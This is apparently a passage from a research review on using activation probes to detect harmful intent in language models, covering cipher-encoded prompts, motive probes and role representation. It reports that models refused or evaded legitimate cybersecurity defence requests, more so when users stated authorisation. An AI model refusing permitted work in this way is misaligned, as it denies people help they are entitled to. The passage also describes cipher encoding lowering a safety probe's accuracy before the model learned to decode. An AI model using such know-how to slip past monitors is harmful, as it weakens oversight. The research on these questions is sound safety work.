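Requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons pose a similar difficulty, because legitimate scientists use the same terms as people who want to build them. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes for the chemical and biological cases and found that a few high-scoring words, such as the name of a disease, could cause a false alarm in a harmless conversation.

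The probe averages the scores in every run of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest results. Training also penalises the probe if its scores vary sharply within a harmless conversation. On biological tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% relative to earlier probes.

The gain is real, but its cause is less certain. He and colleagues attribute it to requiring several pieces of evidence, but the runs overlap, so a single alarming word falls inside 16 of them and could raise all of the eight highest-scoring runs.

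Performance depended heavily on which harmless examples were used. He and colleagues measured it with a version of the AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Their probe scored 96.0% when the harmless examples were general conversations, but 68.3% on a collection where both the harmful and harmless conversations were about biology. The design that Kramár and colleagues had selected fell from 93.4% to 19.6%.

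To isolate the effect of alarming words, the researchers wrote 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous organisms or toxins in contexts such as crossword clues and translations. Every probe did worse on these prompts, as did a language model trained as a classifier. The new probe correctly classified a novelist's request for names of fictional diseases as harmless, although an earlier probe had flagged it. But most probes, including the new one, still flagged questions about how to win a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

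Another experiment gives better evidence that these probes respond to more than the surface of the text. He and colleagues encoded the prompts in five simple ciphers. Llama could not decode them, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.64. After the researchers trained Llama to decode each cipher, the same probe, without retraining, reached 0.97 to 0.99. The signal therefore depends on what the model has decoded, but the probe could still be responding to alarming words in the decoded text.

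### When the words are identical

No probe can distinguish a security tester from an intruder if both send the same words after the same conversation. At best, a probe can estimate how often people who send those words mean harm.

Even a perfect detector cannot tell attackers from defenders by their requests when both ask the same questions. Suppose that 40% of attackers' requests and 40% of defenders' requests come from a shared set of questions, which both groups ask in the same proportions. The detector can rank every other request correctly but can only guess about these. Its AUROC would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92, and at a 1% false-positive rate it would catch only about 60% of the attackers' requests. To do better, a service would need other information, such as the user's history or proof that they have permission to test the system.

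A user can also state their purpose, but an attacker can make the same claim. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to such statements, using 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending live computer systems in a competition. The three models, all from 2024, refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the requests.

| Requests | Refused |
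|---|---|
| Without attack-related terms | 11.2% |
| With attack-related terms | 30.5% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| With both terms and a statement | 50.0% |

When Campbell and colleagues removed students' statements of authorisation from their requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have made the models more likely to refuse. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something risky, but that would not explain the drop, because the requests were otherwise the same. Treating a claim of authorisation as a warning sign could be reasonable if attackers make such claims more often than defenders do. Campbell and colleagues had no attackers' requests to compare, so they could not test this. They also measured refusals, which can differ from a model's internal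 judgement of harm.

### The same act with different motives

A story can describe a character's motive, even though a text cannot prove its author's motive. Researchers can therefore keep the character's act the same, change the motive, and check whether a model's activations change.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) came closest to this test. Wu and Shi wrote descriptions of 70 everyday events, most of them about someone reporting another person's conduct. Each description had four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the motive, which was duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone. They trained a probe for each motive on Gemma 4 12B and applied the probes to a different story, in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened.

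They put the probe's readings on a scale where 0 matches the texts about duty and 1 matches the texts about a wish to harm:

- When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic or to the authorities, the readings for intent to harm were 0.10 and 0.16.
- When he went to a newspaper, the reading was 0.53.
- When the story said that he wanted to harm his colleague, the readings were 0.90 to 1.01.

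Another version only gave the doctor a reason to resent his colleague. This raised the reading by 0.24 on average, on a slightly different scale where 0 matches the texts about concern for others. The act was the same with and without the added sentences, and the story was unlike the training events. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can represent an intent to harm separately from the harmful act. But it comes from one model, and every prompt included an instruction to rate the motive that the probe measured. The signal might be weak or absent when nobody asks about motives, which is the usual situation for a safety monitor.

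Steering was less specific than detection. Wu and Shi steered the model by adding the difference between its average activations for harm and duty until its ratings of intent to harm matched people's. This raised those ratings by 0.70 points on a six-point scale, but also raised ratings of self-interest by 0.83 and of concern for others by 0.25. Steering in this direction seems to affect several judgements about motive, not just hostility.

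The model's answers also tended to attribute less hostility than people's did. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers named a hostile motive, depending on whom the employee told, compared with 0% to 1% of the model's. When the story mentioned a grudge, the model's figure was 55% to 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead, it was 0% to 7%. When the doctor reported the fraud, nine other models also rated his intent to harm lower than people did.

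This does not mean that language models generally assume good intent. Most people approve of reporting fraud, but a model might judge a shove or a threat differently. The models in Campbell and colleagues' study were, if anything, too suspicious of their users.

There is less evidence on whether models distinguish accidental from deliberate harm. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) used stories in which a harm was either a means to someone's goal or a side effect. Like people, Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, rated the harm as more intentional when it was a means and was avoidable. But a foreseen side effect isn't an accident, and the study used the model's stated ratings rather than its activations. No published probe experiment appears to keep an injury the same and vary only whether someone caused it deliberately.

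### Aggressors and defenders

To tell an aggressor from a defender, a model first has to work out who did what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested this in four older models using sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". People judge that sentence closer in meaning to "the author was saved by the lawyer" than to "the author saved the lawyer". Similarity between the models' activations followed the grammar instead, so the sentence with the roles reversed was closer.

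Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, still reliably distinguished the person acting from the person acted on. A probe on whole-sentence activations could therefore miss information present elsewhere in the network. Newer models may also represent these roles more strongly.

Knowing who struck whom is not enough to identify the aggressor, because the person who struck may have been defending themselves. No published study seems to have probed a model's activations for the difference between an aggressor and a defender. The nearest evidence comes from *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), which collected 3,412 South Korean court cases that ended in acquittal, on grounds that included self-defence. A model trained to predict verdicts wrongly found the defendant guilty in 82.93% of them. The paper's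 own system, in which a language model judges the case, argues for the defence and then reconsiders, did so in 16.69%.

A system that acquitted everyone would have wrongly convicted no one in these cases, so the test also needs guilty defendants. In a smaller test with both kinds, adding the defence lawyer cut wrongful convictions from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised wrongful acquittals from 3.93% to 33.93%. The average of the two error rates fell from 28.6% to 22.3%. The lawyer therefore improved the judgements somewhat, but much of its effect was to make the model more reluctant to convict. Jeong and Lee attribute the original bias partly to the case descriptions, which courts write largely from the prosecution's point of view. A model that reads one side's account of a fight could similarly misjudge who started it.

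A direct test on activations looks feasible. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained probes to detect what a speaker wanted from a reply, such as congratulations or blunt criticism. The probes were applied to the activations at a token in a closing passage that was identical for both intentions, so any difference came from the earlier context. The probes did better than a word-count classifier, which scored 0.48, and the signal was present before instruction tuning.

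Researchers could use the same design for violence. Every story could end with the sentence "The torch hit him in the face". In some stories, a woman would swing the torch at a man who was attacking her. In others, she would swing it at a sleeping man or drop it from a ladder. If a probe used only the network's activations at the last word and could still distinguish defence, attack and accident in stories unlike its training examples, it would have to rely on what the network had inferred from the earlier events.
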